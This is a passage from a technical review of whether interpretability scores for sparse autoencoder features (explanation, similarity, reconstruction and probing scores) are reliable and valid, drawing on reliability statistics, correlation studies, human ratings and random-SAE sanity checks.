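The zero and negative values for simulation and purity make the rankings look less consistent than they are. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret a negative ICC as rankings that agree less than chance, but their version of the ICC also falls when all features score higher in one draw than in another, as happened in their data. The average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Random draws of passages for different features in different models shouldn't produce such similar patterns, so something in the procedure, perhaps the random seeds, probably moved all the scores together.

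A shift like this doesn't change which features rank highest. One can roughly remove it using the published averages and standard deviations, assuming that every draw covered the same features. The ICC for simulation then rises to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, and the ICC for purity rises to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.01 on Apertus. These values are still very poor, so the shift explains the negative ICCs but not the unreliability.

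The problem with detection is instead that the features' scores hardly differ. The judge classified only 20 passages per feature, 10 that activated it and 10 that did not. One changed answer therefore moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation across features in the draw experiment. More test passages would reduce the error, and a more varied set of features would raise the ICC even if the error stayed the same.

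Fuzzing scores had little room to differ because they were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The averages in all the experiments were between 0.51 and 0.58. Language-model judges did far better in the Neuronpedia tests that Chen examined. The low ICCs may therefore come from a weak version of the test, or one too hard for the judge, and may not apply to fuzzing in general.

Some of the high ICCs may be too high. The judge scored all paraphrases of an explanation on the same passages, so a feature that happened to get easy passages would score well under every wording, and this luck would raise the ICC as if it were a stable property of the feature. The ICCs for different explainers may have the same problem. An ICC of 0.85 for detection shows that the choice between these two explainers matters little when the passages are fixed, but not that another team using other passages would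 get similar scores.

The corpus results are the hardest to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature was explained as "Diseases, infections, and medical conditions" on Wikipedia and as something about computer viruses on GitHub. Its simulation scores stayed fairly high, between 0.69 and 0.88, perhaps because it responds broadly to viruses and infection. A feature that responded to diseases in encyclopaedias and to something unrelated in code could score differently on each corpus without any measurement error. Of the 258 Pythia features that activated at least once on the Pile sample, only 215 activated on the Wikipedia sample.

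Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't explain why scores from the Pile and C4 agree poorly, because both corpora contain general text. This is plausible, but changing the corpus also changes the passages, and new passages from the same corpus are enough to make scores disagree. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to draw several sets of passages from each corpus and check whether scores agree better within a corpus than between corpora.

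Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They used only one judge, one layer of each model and at most 267 features per condition, so they don't claim that the results hold for other judges, layers or types of SAE.

Scores that use no language model also have sampling error. A feature that fires on 0.14% of tokens should fire about 14 times in a sample of 10,000 tokens. If the firings are independent, the standard error of that count is about 3.7, or roughly a quarter of the count. A similarity score computed from those 14 examples would also vary from sample to sample.

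### Why averages can be stable when individual scores aren't

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) concludes that one run is enough to compare SAEs by their average explanation score. This is compatible with the low ICCs because independent errors mostly cancel in an average.

The detection scores on Pythia, for example, had a standard deviation of about 0.056 across features. With an ICC of 0.178, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the errors and only 0.023 for the true scores. If the true scores of two features differ by 0.023 and the errors are normally distributed, a single draw for each feature will put them in the right order only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

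Now suppose the true average scores of two SAEs differ by the same 0.023, and a researcher scores 250 random features from each. The standard error of each average is $0.056/\sqrt{250}\approx0.0035$, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.005. The true difference is more than four times as large, so the researcher will almost always rank the SAEs correctly. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 in all five draws, while the scores of individual features varied much more.

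Averaging over features doesn't remove errors that all the features share. The average simulation score on Pythia went from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and scoring more than 239 features would not have removed that shift. A stable average is therefore good evidence about a whole SAE only if no error shifts all the scores together, and it is never evidence that the individual scores are reliable.

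### How errors limit agreement between scores

Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with each other, even if they measure exactly the same thing. Suppose two scores follow the true-score model, with $X=T_X+E_X$ and $Y=T_Y+E_Y$. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with both true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, so

$$\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)=\operatorname{cov}(T_X,T_Y).$$

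But the errors do increase the standard deviations in the denominator of the correlation. A score's reliability is $\rho_X=\sigma_{T_X}^2/\sigma_X^2$, so $\sigma_{T_X}=\sigma_X\sqrt{\rho_X}$, and the same holds for $Y$. The observed correlation is therefore

$$r_{XY}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(T_X,T_Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}=r_{T_XT_Y}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}.$$

Psychologists call this attenuation. On Pythia, the ICCs under new draws were 0.349 for fuzzing and 0.178 for detection. If the true scores were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would still be only

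$$1\times\sqrt{0.349\times0.178}\approx0.25.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.11 on Apertus. On Pythia, a correlation of 0.2 between fuzzing and detection would be close to the highest one could expect, so it would not show that the two scores measure different properties.

The limit of 0.25 depends on several assumptions. It assumes that the ICCs are accurate, and using the ends of their 95% confidence intervals gives limits from about 0.19 to 0.31. It also assumes that the features vary about as much as those in the study, since a more varied set would have a higher reliability. The errors of the two scores must be independent too, which is doubtful if both use the same passages and explanation. An unlucky draw of passages could produce a bad explanation that lowers both scores, and the correlation could then exceed the limit. The calculation covers only the error from drawing passages.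 Changing the explainer or the judge as well would probably lower the limit.

The same formula applies when a researcher uses a score to predict something else. A single detection score with a reliability of 0.178 could not correlate above $\sqrt{0.178}\approx0.42$ with even a perfect measure of monosemanticity.

Averaging each Pythia feature's scores over five draws would increase reliability to about 0.73 for fuzzing and 0.52 for detection, and would raise the highest expected correlation between the two scores to 0.62. Detection would need 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draws before comparing SAEs, and reporting either the ICC or the overlap between the top-ranked features.

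### When the features themselves change

Training a new SAE on the same activations changes the features as well as their scores. If feature 500 scores 0.9 in one SAE and 0.6 in another, the difference doesn't measure the score's reliability, because the two may be different features with the same number. To test reliability across SAEs, a researcher would first have to find pairs of features that match.

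*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. It paired each feature with a partner in the other SAE and counted the two as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

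Shared features had better explanation scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The Supreme Court feature could be monosemantic and have a reliable score even if no other training run produced it.

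In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and matched features by their decoder directions alone. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The 75% average is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the models, SAEs and matching rules were different.

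The features that rarely reappeared also fired less often, and their explanations tended to be about spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". The stable features more often had explanations about phrases or grammar, and were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect detection score. As a group, the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they weren't just noise, but each SAE divided that region up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data that contained 100 known directions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

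Average scores can hide such changes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations. The average explanation score changed only moderately with the amount of data, and not in a consistent direction, but the features changed a great deal. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched features in the SAE trained on 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. Looser matches could be misleading. One paired a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

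Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features that contributed most to the model's predictions were less reproducible than random features. They ranked features by how much the predictions got worse when they set each feature to zero. In the five most affected models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 features on average had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

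The cause was a single direction in activation space, which accounted for most of the variance because a few of the model's activations were extremely large. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one feature that points along it, or with many that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Each training run found a different set of such features. Removing one of them disrupted the cancellation and damaged the model's predictions, which made the feature look important. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5%.

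The dominant direction also inflated the reconstruction scores. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations, but almost all of that variance lay along that one direction. They failed to explain 33% of the variance in the other directions combined.

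## Whether the scores agree with one another and with people

Two scores that both measure monosemanticity should rank units in much the same order, apart from random measurement error. But scores can also agree for other reasons. For example, two explanation scores may both rise when a topic is easy for the judge. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to distinguish these sources of agreement.

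### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The matrix needs at least two constructs and at least two methods of measuring each. Suppose the constructs are monosemanticity and influence (how much a unit affects the model's output). In one method, a language model rates the unit after seeing examples, and in the other, a researcher computes a number from a formula. Every unit then has four scores. The invented table below gives the correlations between them, first for a good set of scores and then for a bad set. The diagonal shows how well each score agrees with itself when someone repeats the procedure.

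| | Monosemanticity, judge | Influence, judge | Monosemanticity, formula | Influence, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity, judge | 0.8 / 0.8 | | | |
| Influence, judge | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 | | |
| Monosemanticity, formula | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.8 | |
| Influence, formula | 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 |

Scores for the same construct should correlate well even when the methods differ, and more strongly than scores for different constructs that share a method. In the good set, these correlations are 0.6 and 0.2. In the bad set, they are 0.2 and 0.6, so its scores mostly reflect who or what did the measuring.

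Both sets come from a simple model in which each score is the sum of a construct, a bias specific to the method, and random error. The construct accounts for a share $c$ of the variance and the method for a share $m$. If all the parts are independent, two scores correlate at $c+m$ when they share both construct and method, at $c$ when they share only the construct, at $m$ when they share only the method, and at 0 when they share neither. The good set has $c=0.6$ and $m=0.2$, and the bad set has $c=0.2$ and $m=0.6$.

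Suppose a researcher has only two monosemanticity scores, and both depend on the same judge in the same way. The scores correlate at 0.8 in both the good set and the bad set, so the researcher can't tell the two sets apart without a second method and a second construct.

### An early test on neurons and SAE features

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied the matrix to 100 neurons and 100 SAE features drawn at random from the middle of the language model Pythia-70M. The two constructs were readability, which is how easily a person can understand what a unit represents, and faithfulness, which is how much the unit matters to the model's output. Readability is close to monosemanticity, although a person could also understand a unit with two clear meanings.

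To measure faithfulness, they changed the model's activation vector $h$ and observed the output. One kind of change removes a unit's direction $v$:

$$h'=h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

The other adds a tiny amount of $v$. They measured the effect on the prediction loss, on the whole distribution of predicted tokens, and on the logit of either the correct token or the predicted one. They left out one combination that took too long to compute, which left seven measures.

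Most of their readability measures compare tokens. For the input side, they collected the tokens that activated a unit most strongly, along with the context words that contributed most to those activations. For the output side, they set the unit to a high activation and collected the tokens that became most likely. They then measured how similar the tokens' embeddings were or, on the input side only, how often the tokens occurred together in text. They also computed the simulation score of Bills and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge.

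Before looking at agreement, Li and colleagues rejected every measure with a reliability below 0.9. The simulation score failed because its results changed too much when they repeated it. Both co-occurrence measures and one faithfulness measure failed because they varied between samples of text. The check across samples was more lenient than it sounds, because it used Cronbach's alpha over ten batches, which can reach 0.9 when each batch has a reliability of only 0.47.

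They measured agreement between the surviving measures with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of units that two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, so they agreed on the order of about three pairs in four. Their correlations with the readability measures were only 0.0 to 0.3. Results for two other layers and for GPT-2 were similar, usually within 0.1.

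This is weaker evidence of discriminant validity than its resemblance to the good set in the invented table suggests. All the faithfulness measures involve changing the model and measuring the effect on its output, and no readability measure that passed the screening does the same. Low correlations between the two groups could therefore reflect different methods as well as different constructs. The faithfulness measures also agreed more closely when they shared a kind of change or a way of measuring the effect, so part of their agreement comes from the method.

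The comparison between input and output readability is more convincing. Li and colleagues used the same embedding formula for both scores, yet the correlation between the two was below 0.15. A large bias from the formula should have made them agree more. The low correlation also fits Hoang's finding that a feature can have clear inputs without having one clear effect on the output.

### The rejected score did well

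Three people rated the same 200 units from 1 to 5, separately for the input and output sides. They agreed well with one another, with an average $\tau$ of 0.77 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs. This is how the simulation score and the best input measure compared with their input ratings:

| | Kendall | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation score (rejected) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

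The simulation score, which Li and colleagues rejected, agreed with the human ratings almost as well as embedding similarity did, and slightly better by Pearson correlation. Random error lowers correlations, so averaging the simulation score over several runs would probably have put it ahead. Li and colleagues recommend embedding similarity partly because it is much cheaper than the simulation score, which cost about a dollar per unit. The lower cost is a good reason to use embedding similarity for screening large numbers of units, but the human ratings don't show that it is the more valid score.

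Embedding similarity also had an advantage in this comparison because it used the same lists of tokens that the raters saw. The simulation score came from passages of text, so shared material explains less of its agreement with the raters. The simulation score's correlation with the raters' judgements of the output side was only 0.09, as one would want from a score for inputs.

All of these correlations pool neurons with SAE features, which scored higher on average on every measure. Pooling can create agreement by itself, because two scores that only separate SAE features from neurons would still correlate across the 200 units. A researcher would have to compute the correlation among SAE features alone to find out whether a score can be used to pick the better of two SAE features.

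One feature responded to compass directions such as "north" and "eastern". It ranked first of the 200 units by embedding similarity, third by simulation and 172nd by one of the co-occurrence measures. A passage often mentions only one direction, so the words seldom occur together even though they belong to one obvious category.

### Newer comparisons of explanation scores

Later work supports the worry about reliability but not the decision to discard explanation scores. Van der Ben and colleagues traced much of the unreliability to the choice of passages, which a researcher can reduce by drawing more of them. Paulo and Belrose then compared five scores on the same 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, using 100 prompts per feature for every score except the human one. The table gives Pearson correlations:

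| | Passage embeddings | Intruder, language model | Intruder, human | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, language model | 0.51 | | | |
| Intruder, human | 0.48 | 0.84 | | |
| Fuzzing | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | |
| Detection | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Fuzzing and detection both use a written explanation, while human intruder detection uses neither an explanation nor a language model. Fuzzing still correlated with the human scores at 0.69, which is some of the best evidence that an explanation score reflects something about the feature itself. But the sample had only 56 features, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.52 to 0.81 for fuzzing and from 0.27 to 0.67 for detection.

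The pattern also suggests a method effect, with the scores falling into two groups depending on whether the evaluator can tell which token activated the feature. Intruder detection and fuzzing both mark tokens in the passages and rely on the marks, whereas detection shows whole passages without them. The embedding model receives the marks, but Paulo and Belrose point out that it probably can't make sense of them. Fuzzing agreed better than detection with both versions of intruder detection, and the embedding score agreed best with detection.

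Fuzzing and detection correlated at 0.71, far above the ceiling of about 0.25 for single draws on Pythia. The larger number of prompts must have raised the correlation, and these features may also have varied more in quality. But both scores also use the same explanation, so a bad one would lower both. In an earlier comparison by Paulo and colleagues, which Zhang and Wang summarise, a combination of fuzzing and detection scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores. All three scores depend on written explanations, so the result can't separate the quality of the features from the quality of the explanations.

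### Similarity scores and the encoder

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* compares TMS, which measures how many active SAE features two images share, with MS, which measures how similar the images look to an encoder. The study covers 54 SAEs and computes a separate rank correlation across the features of each. These correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.93:

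| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.22 | 0.90 |

For DINOv3, 16 of the 18 correlations were above 0.75. The study attributes the weaker agreement for CLIP to anisotropy, the clustering of its embeddings. Clustering does raise MS, but it can't fully explain why the two scores rank features differently, because agreement also varied between SAEs for the same CLIP encoder. Among the BatchTopK SAEs, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.35 with 10 active features per image and 0.87 to 0.90 with 64.

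Some of the agreement may arise because, in these comparisons, the encoder used to compute MS was the same model whose activations the SAE was trained to reconstruct. If two images activate the same features at similar strengths, the SAE reconstructs similar vectors for them. If the reconstruction is accurate, the original vectors must be similar too, so both TMS and MS will be high. This would fit the CLIP results, because $R^2$ rose from about 0.68 to 0.89 as the number of active features went from 10 to 64. It doesn't fit the BLIP2 results, where the correlation was already about 0.80 with 10 active features and an $R^2$ of about 0.63. Computing MS with an encoder unrelated to the SAE would be a fairer test.

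The study also compares TMS with the variance of the embeddings of the images that activate a feature. The correlations were between −0.45 and −0.94, so features with a higher TMS tended to activate on images with more similar embeddings. But both measures use the same threshold to select images, and the embeddings again come from the model the SAE was trained on. These results are better evidence that TMS measures image similarity than that it measures monosemanticity.

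A feature can have a low monosemanticity score (MS) even when people would easily recognise its concept. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* trained an SAE with 50 features on vectors for fashion products, then had a language model label each feature from its top products. Features with broader labels generally had a lower MS. But the six features whose labels referred to women's products included both the highest MS of all 50 (0.201) and the lowest (0.076). Women's clothing is a recognisable concept, but it covers products as different as dresses and lingerie.

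Different scores can also share a name. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, study a "monosemanticity score" that has nothing to do with the similarity of inputs. For a neuron with activation $z$ on some input, it is

$$\phi(z)=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2},$$

where $\bar z$ is the neuron's average activation and $S^2$ its variance. To validate the score, they used sparse probing to find the ten most monosemantic neurons in each of several Pythia models. The score was higher on inputs that contained a neuron's concept than on other inputs, and higher than for randomly chosen neurons.

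This result was nearly inevitable, because probing selects neurons whose activation is unusual when a concept is present, and $\phi$ measures how unusual an activation is. If a neuron is 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, $\phi$ is $(1-p)/p$ whenever it is active. With nine equally common concepts, a neuron that responds to one of them scores 8 on those inputs. A neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts scores 3.5, still far above the average of 1 over all inputs. The score may be useful for finding rare activations, but its agreement with probing is little evidence that those activations have one meaning.

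### Agreement between whole dictionaries

Reconstruction scores apply to a whole SAE, so comparing them with explanation scores requires averaging the explanation scores over the SAE's features. Zhang and Wang did this for 246 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. The rank correlation between loss recovered and the average explanation score was −0.66 across all the SAEs and −0.88 among the smallest. Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would therefore usually have led to poor explanation scores.

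Zhang and Wang interpret this as a trade-off in which a small SAE must give up some interpretability to reconstruct activations well. The number of active features could produce such a trade-off. Allowing more features to be active improves reconstruction, but each one then fires on a wider range of inputs and becomes harder to describe. Pach and colleagues' results for MS showed the same pattern. Reconstruction was therefore a misleading proxy for monosemanticity here, since it improved as interpretability fell.

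Reconstruction measures agree closely with one another. Across 610 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found rank correlations between −0.97 and −1.00 when they compared mean squared error with $R^2$ and with the cosine similarity of the original and reconstructed vectors. The correlations are negative because error falls as reconstruction improves, while the other two measures rise. This agreement is unsurprising, since all three measures compare the same two vectors. The choice among them has little effect on how SAEs rank, but the correlations do not show whether reconstruction quality corresponds to meaning.

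Two tests that were supposed to measure how well SAEs separate concepts turned out to follow reconstruction as well. Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the features most relevant to one class and checks whether that class suffers more than others. RAVEL swaps features between two entities to see whether one attribute changes on its own. Zhang and Wang expected SAEs to do well on both if their features were interpretable and not redundant, so they built a combined measure by ranking the SAEs on each property and multiplying the ranks. They then compared it with loss recovered:

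| Number of features | Probe perturbation: loss recovered | Probe perturbation: combined measure | RAVEL: loss recovered | RAVEL: combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.83 | −0.18 | 0.98 | −0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| 65,000 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.96 | −0.19 |

The George Washington Social Intelligence Test failed in the same way, since it turned out to measure mostly verbal ability. The likely reason here is that changing an SAE's features can't cleanly change an attribute the SAE hasn't captured, however interpretable those features are.

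Other tests fit expectations better, though not strongly. Sparse probing correlated at 0.26 with a combination of loss recovered and explanation score. In a test that tries to remove knowledge about bioweapons by switching features off, success correlated at 0.49 with the explanation score and at −0.56 with loss recovered.

Zhang and Wang note that "sparsity" can mean either a low L0 or low firing rates. The two measures can rank SAEs in opposite orders. For example, an SAE with 4,096 features and 50 active per input has a lower L0 than one with 65,536 features and 200 active, but its average feature fires on 1.2% of inputs, compared with 0.3% for the larger SAE. Two papers that report opposite relationships between sparsity and interpretability may therefore be measuring sparsity differently.

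Zhang and Wang tested whether pairs of features within an SAE that had similar decoder directions also had similar explanations. Over 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the SAEs. This test measures redundancy rather than monosemanticity, but the result suggests that written explanations capture some of the information in the features' directions.

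### What people are judging

Pach and colleagues asked people on the online platform Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of units, showing them the 16 images that most strongly activated each unit. Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, and the researchers used the majority answer. In the 2025 preprint, this answer matched the unit with the higher MS in 79.0% of cases, slightly less than the 82.8% in the published version. When the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 55.7%, not far above chance. When they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, agreement was 93.5% in the preprint's text and 100% in its appendix.

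The overall agreement rate depends on which pairs people saw. Pach and colleagues chose many pairs with large differences in score, but most pairs of features within one SAE have similar scores. In one of their SAEs, MS had a standard deviation of 0.19. If the scores were roughly normal, more than half of randomly chosen pairs would differ by less than 0.2, and people would agree with MS on about 70% of pairs. MS is therefore better at separating very good features from very bad ones than at ranking features in general.

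MS values based on CLIP are much higher than those based on DINOv2, but the two matched people's judgments about equally often on the same pairs. Embedding geometry can make the size of an MS value misleading without changing the ranking of the units much.

People answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" This is close to the similarity definition of monosemanticity, which differs from whether a unit has one meaning. People would probably choose the images for a koala feature over those for a feature for the colour blue, although both features have one meaning.

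Showing only the top images also hides any concept that activates the unit weakly. It can even miss a second concept that activates the unit as strongly as the first. If that concept accounts for one in 20 of the strongest activations, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 images will show it. Agreement between people and MS is therefore agreement that the top images are similar, and both could be wrong about the rest.

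In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) address part of the problem by cropping each image to the region that activated the unit. This should help when a unit for signatures and dates fires on contracts that look alike. They also measure clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy separately instead of combining them into one score. But they too start from the most strongly activating examples, so they will still miss any concept that appears only at weaker activations.

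Li and colleagues gave their raters different instructions. Raters could give a high rating to tokens that shared a topic, a grammatical role or a form such as a common suffix, so a unit for past-tense verbs could score well. But they still saw only the top tokens, without the surrounding passages, which makes it hard to recognise a feature whose meaning depends on context, such as one for "stop" in "don't stop".

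Intruder detection covers more of a unit's behaviour because the passages come from every level of activation. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% at the highest activation levels. Guessing would give 20% in both cases. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The human scores were usually higher than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the language model wasn't finding patterns that people can't see.

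Human scores correlated with those of five language models at values from 0.64 for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 0.84 for Claude. The four larger models' scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91. These models may share some tendencies that people lack, but the human scores were also noisier. A person saw only 10 to 20 prompts for most features, and with 15 prompts a score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

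Two people's scores correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 features, with only three to five prompts per feature. If they had seen different prompts, chance should have lowered that correlation a lot, so they probably saw the same ones. Some of their agreement would then come from some prompts being easier than others. Repeating the test with people who don't study SAEs professionally would also be useful.

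To study monosemanticity itself, researchers would show raters examples from the whole range of activations, with the responsible tokens or image regions marked, and ask them to name what the examples have in common and say whether any example needs a second explanation. The intruder task comes closest to this, although a rater can find the intruder by noticing that the other examples resemble one another, without being able to name a concept.

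### The missing comparisons

The table summarises the main comparisons. The correlations use different coefficients and different samples of units, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Scores compared | Agreement | Level | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and human ratings | 0.56 | Unit | The same lists of tokens |
| Simulation and human ratings | 0.54 | Unit | Strongly activating text |
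| MS and human choices | 79% of pairs | Unit | A focus on similar images |
| MS and TMS | 0.22 to 0.93 | Unit | Images, activations and the model behind the SAE |
| Fuzzing and human intruder detection | 0.69 | Unit | Marked tokens |
| Detection and human intruder detection | 0.50 | Unit | A choice between active and inactive passages |
| Language-model and human intruder detection | 0.84 | Unit | The whole task |
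| Fuzzing and detection | 0.71 | Unit | The written explanation |
| Passage embeddings and fuzzing or detection | 0.46 or 0.58 | Unit | Passages |
| Mean squared error and other reconstruction measures | −0.97 to −1.00 | Dictionary | The same two vectors |
| Loss recovered and explanation score | −0.66 | Dictionary | Probably both depend on the number of active features |

The most important gap is that none of these comparisons correlates a unit's selectivity for labelled concepts with its explanation score, MS or intruder score. Labels are the only independent standard for the matching definition, so without this comparison it is unclear whether a feature that is easy to explain also covers its whole concept.

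The table also doesn't report how a unit's firing rate correlates with its other scores. Firing rate, rather than monosemanticity, could plausibly explain why scores agree, since several formulas favour units that seldom fire. If two scores each correlate at 0.7 with how rarely a unit fires and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. Many of the correlations in the table are around that size. A researcher could check for this by comparing units that fire equally often, as Zhang and Wang did when they tested dominant features.

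The cell for single-unit reconstruction is also empty, but this is because reconstruction error has no agreed value for a single feature.

A fully crossed study would score a few hundred features from one SAE on the same labelled text. It would measure each feature's monosemanticity by selectivity for the labels, explanations, similarity and human intruder detection. It would also measure firing rate, and would use at least two methods each for breadth of concept and influence on the output. About 500 features would give an estimate of a correlation of 0.5 to within roughly 0.07, compared with about 0.2 for the 56 features that Paulo and Belrose used. Human scoring would be the most expensive part, but people could score just a random subset.

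## Whether the scores pass tests with known answers

A score can be repeatable and agree with other scores but still rank units in the wrong order. Tests with known answers can detect this. For example, a dictionary of correct features should score higher than one of wrong features, and a trained SAE should presumably score higher than one with random weights. Oikarinen and colleagues tested formulas in this way by altering labels. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a score is valid, because easy cases can differ in many ways besides monosemanticity. A failure is more informative, but only if the researchers were right about the answer.

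### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training is restricted. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and fixed, but the encoder still learns when each feature should fire. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions are random and fixed, so the SAE can learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions start random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

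They tested explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing. For causal editing they used RAVEL, the feature-swapping test. After a swap from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving the others alone. These are results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

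| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average explanation score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the best baseline. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that these scores therefore can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

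"Match" overstates how close the baselines come to trained SAEs. The headline comparisons for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different baselines, and neither baseline did well on both tasks. The paper also reports significance tests for 30 comparisons per score, covering two language models and two types of SAE. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of the 30 on probing and 20 on editing, even with only three runs each. Most of the gaps are probably real, though often small.

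The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen feature can reach a given true direction is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out an exact match but not a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for an edit to work. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score dropped to about 0.55, so in this layer the score did distinguish learned directions from random ones.

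In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, editing scores were between 0.48 and 0.53 for trained SAEs and baselines alike. An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5, since it would fail to change the target but would leave everything else intact. One collapsed baseline, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy no better than guessing, still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The baselines probably scored about as well as the trained SAEs here because editing barely worked for any of the SAEs.

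### Which half of the SAE a score depends on

Explanation scores and sparse probing use only a feature's activations, which come from the encoder. Two of the three baselines have a trained encoder, so high scores for their features aren't surprising. David Chanin tested this dependence in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* with two damaged copies of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One copy kept the encoder but had its decoder directions shuffled among the features. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the number of active features about the same.

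| SAE | Explanation score | Probing with five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined the RAVEL score but didn't change the other two. Not responding to the shuffle is fine for a score based on the single-concept definition, because a feature's decoder direction doesn't affect which inputs activate it, but it would be a serious flaw in a score based on the single-role definition.

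The frozen encoder is therefore the most important baseline for explanation scores, and the trained SAE clearly beat it. Only about 30% of frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7, while the trained features averaged 0.90. Chanin's random SAE also scored well below the trained one, but its probing accuracy still beat guessing by about two thirds as much as the trained SAE's did. This is probably because, as Korznikov and colleagues suggest, a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with almost any concept by chance.

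### SAEs trained on random networks

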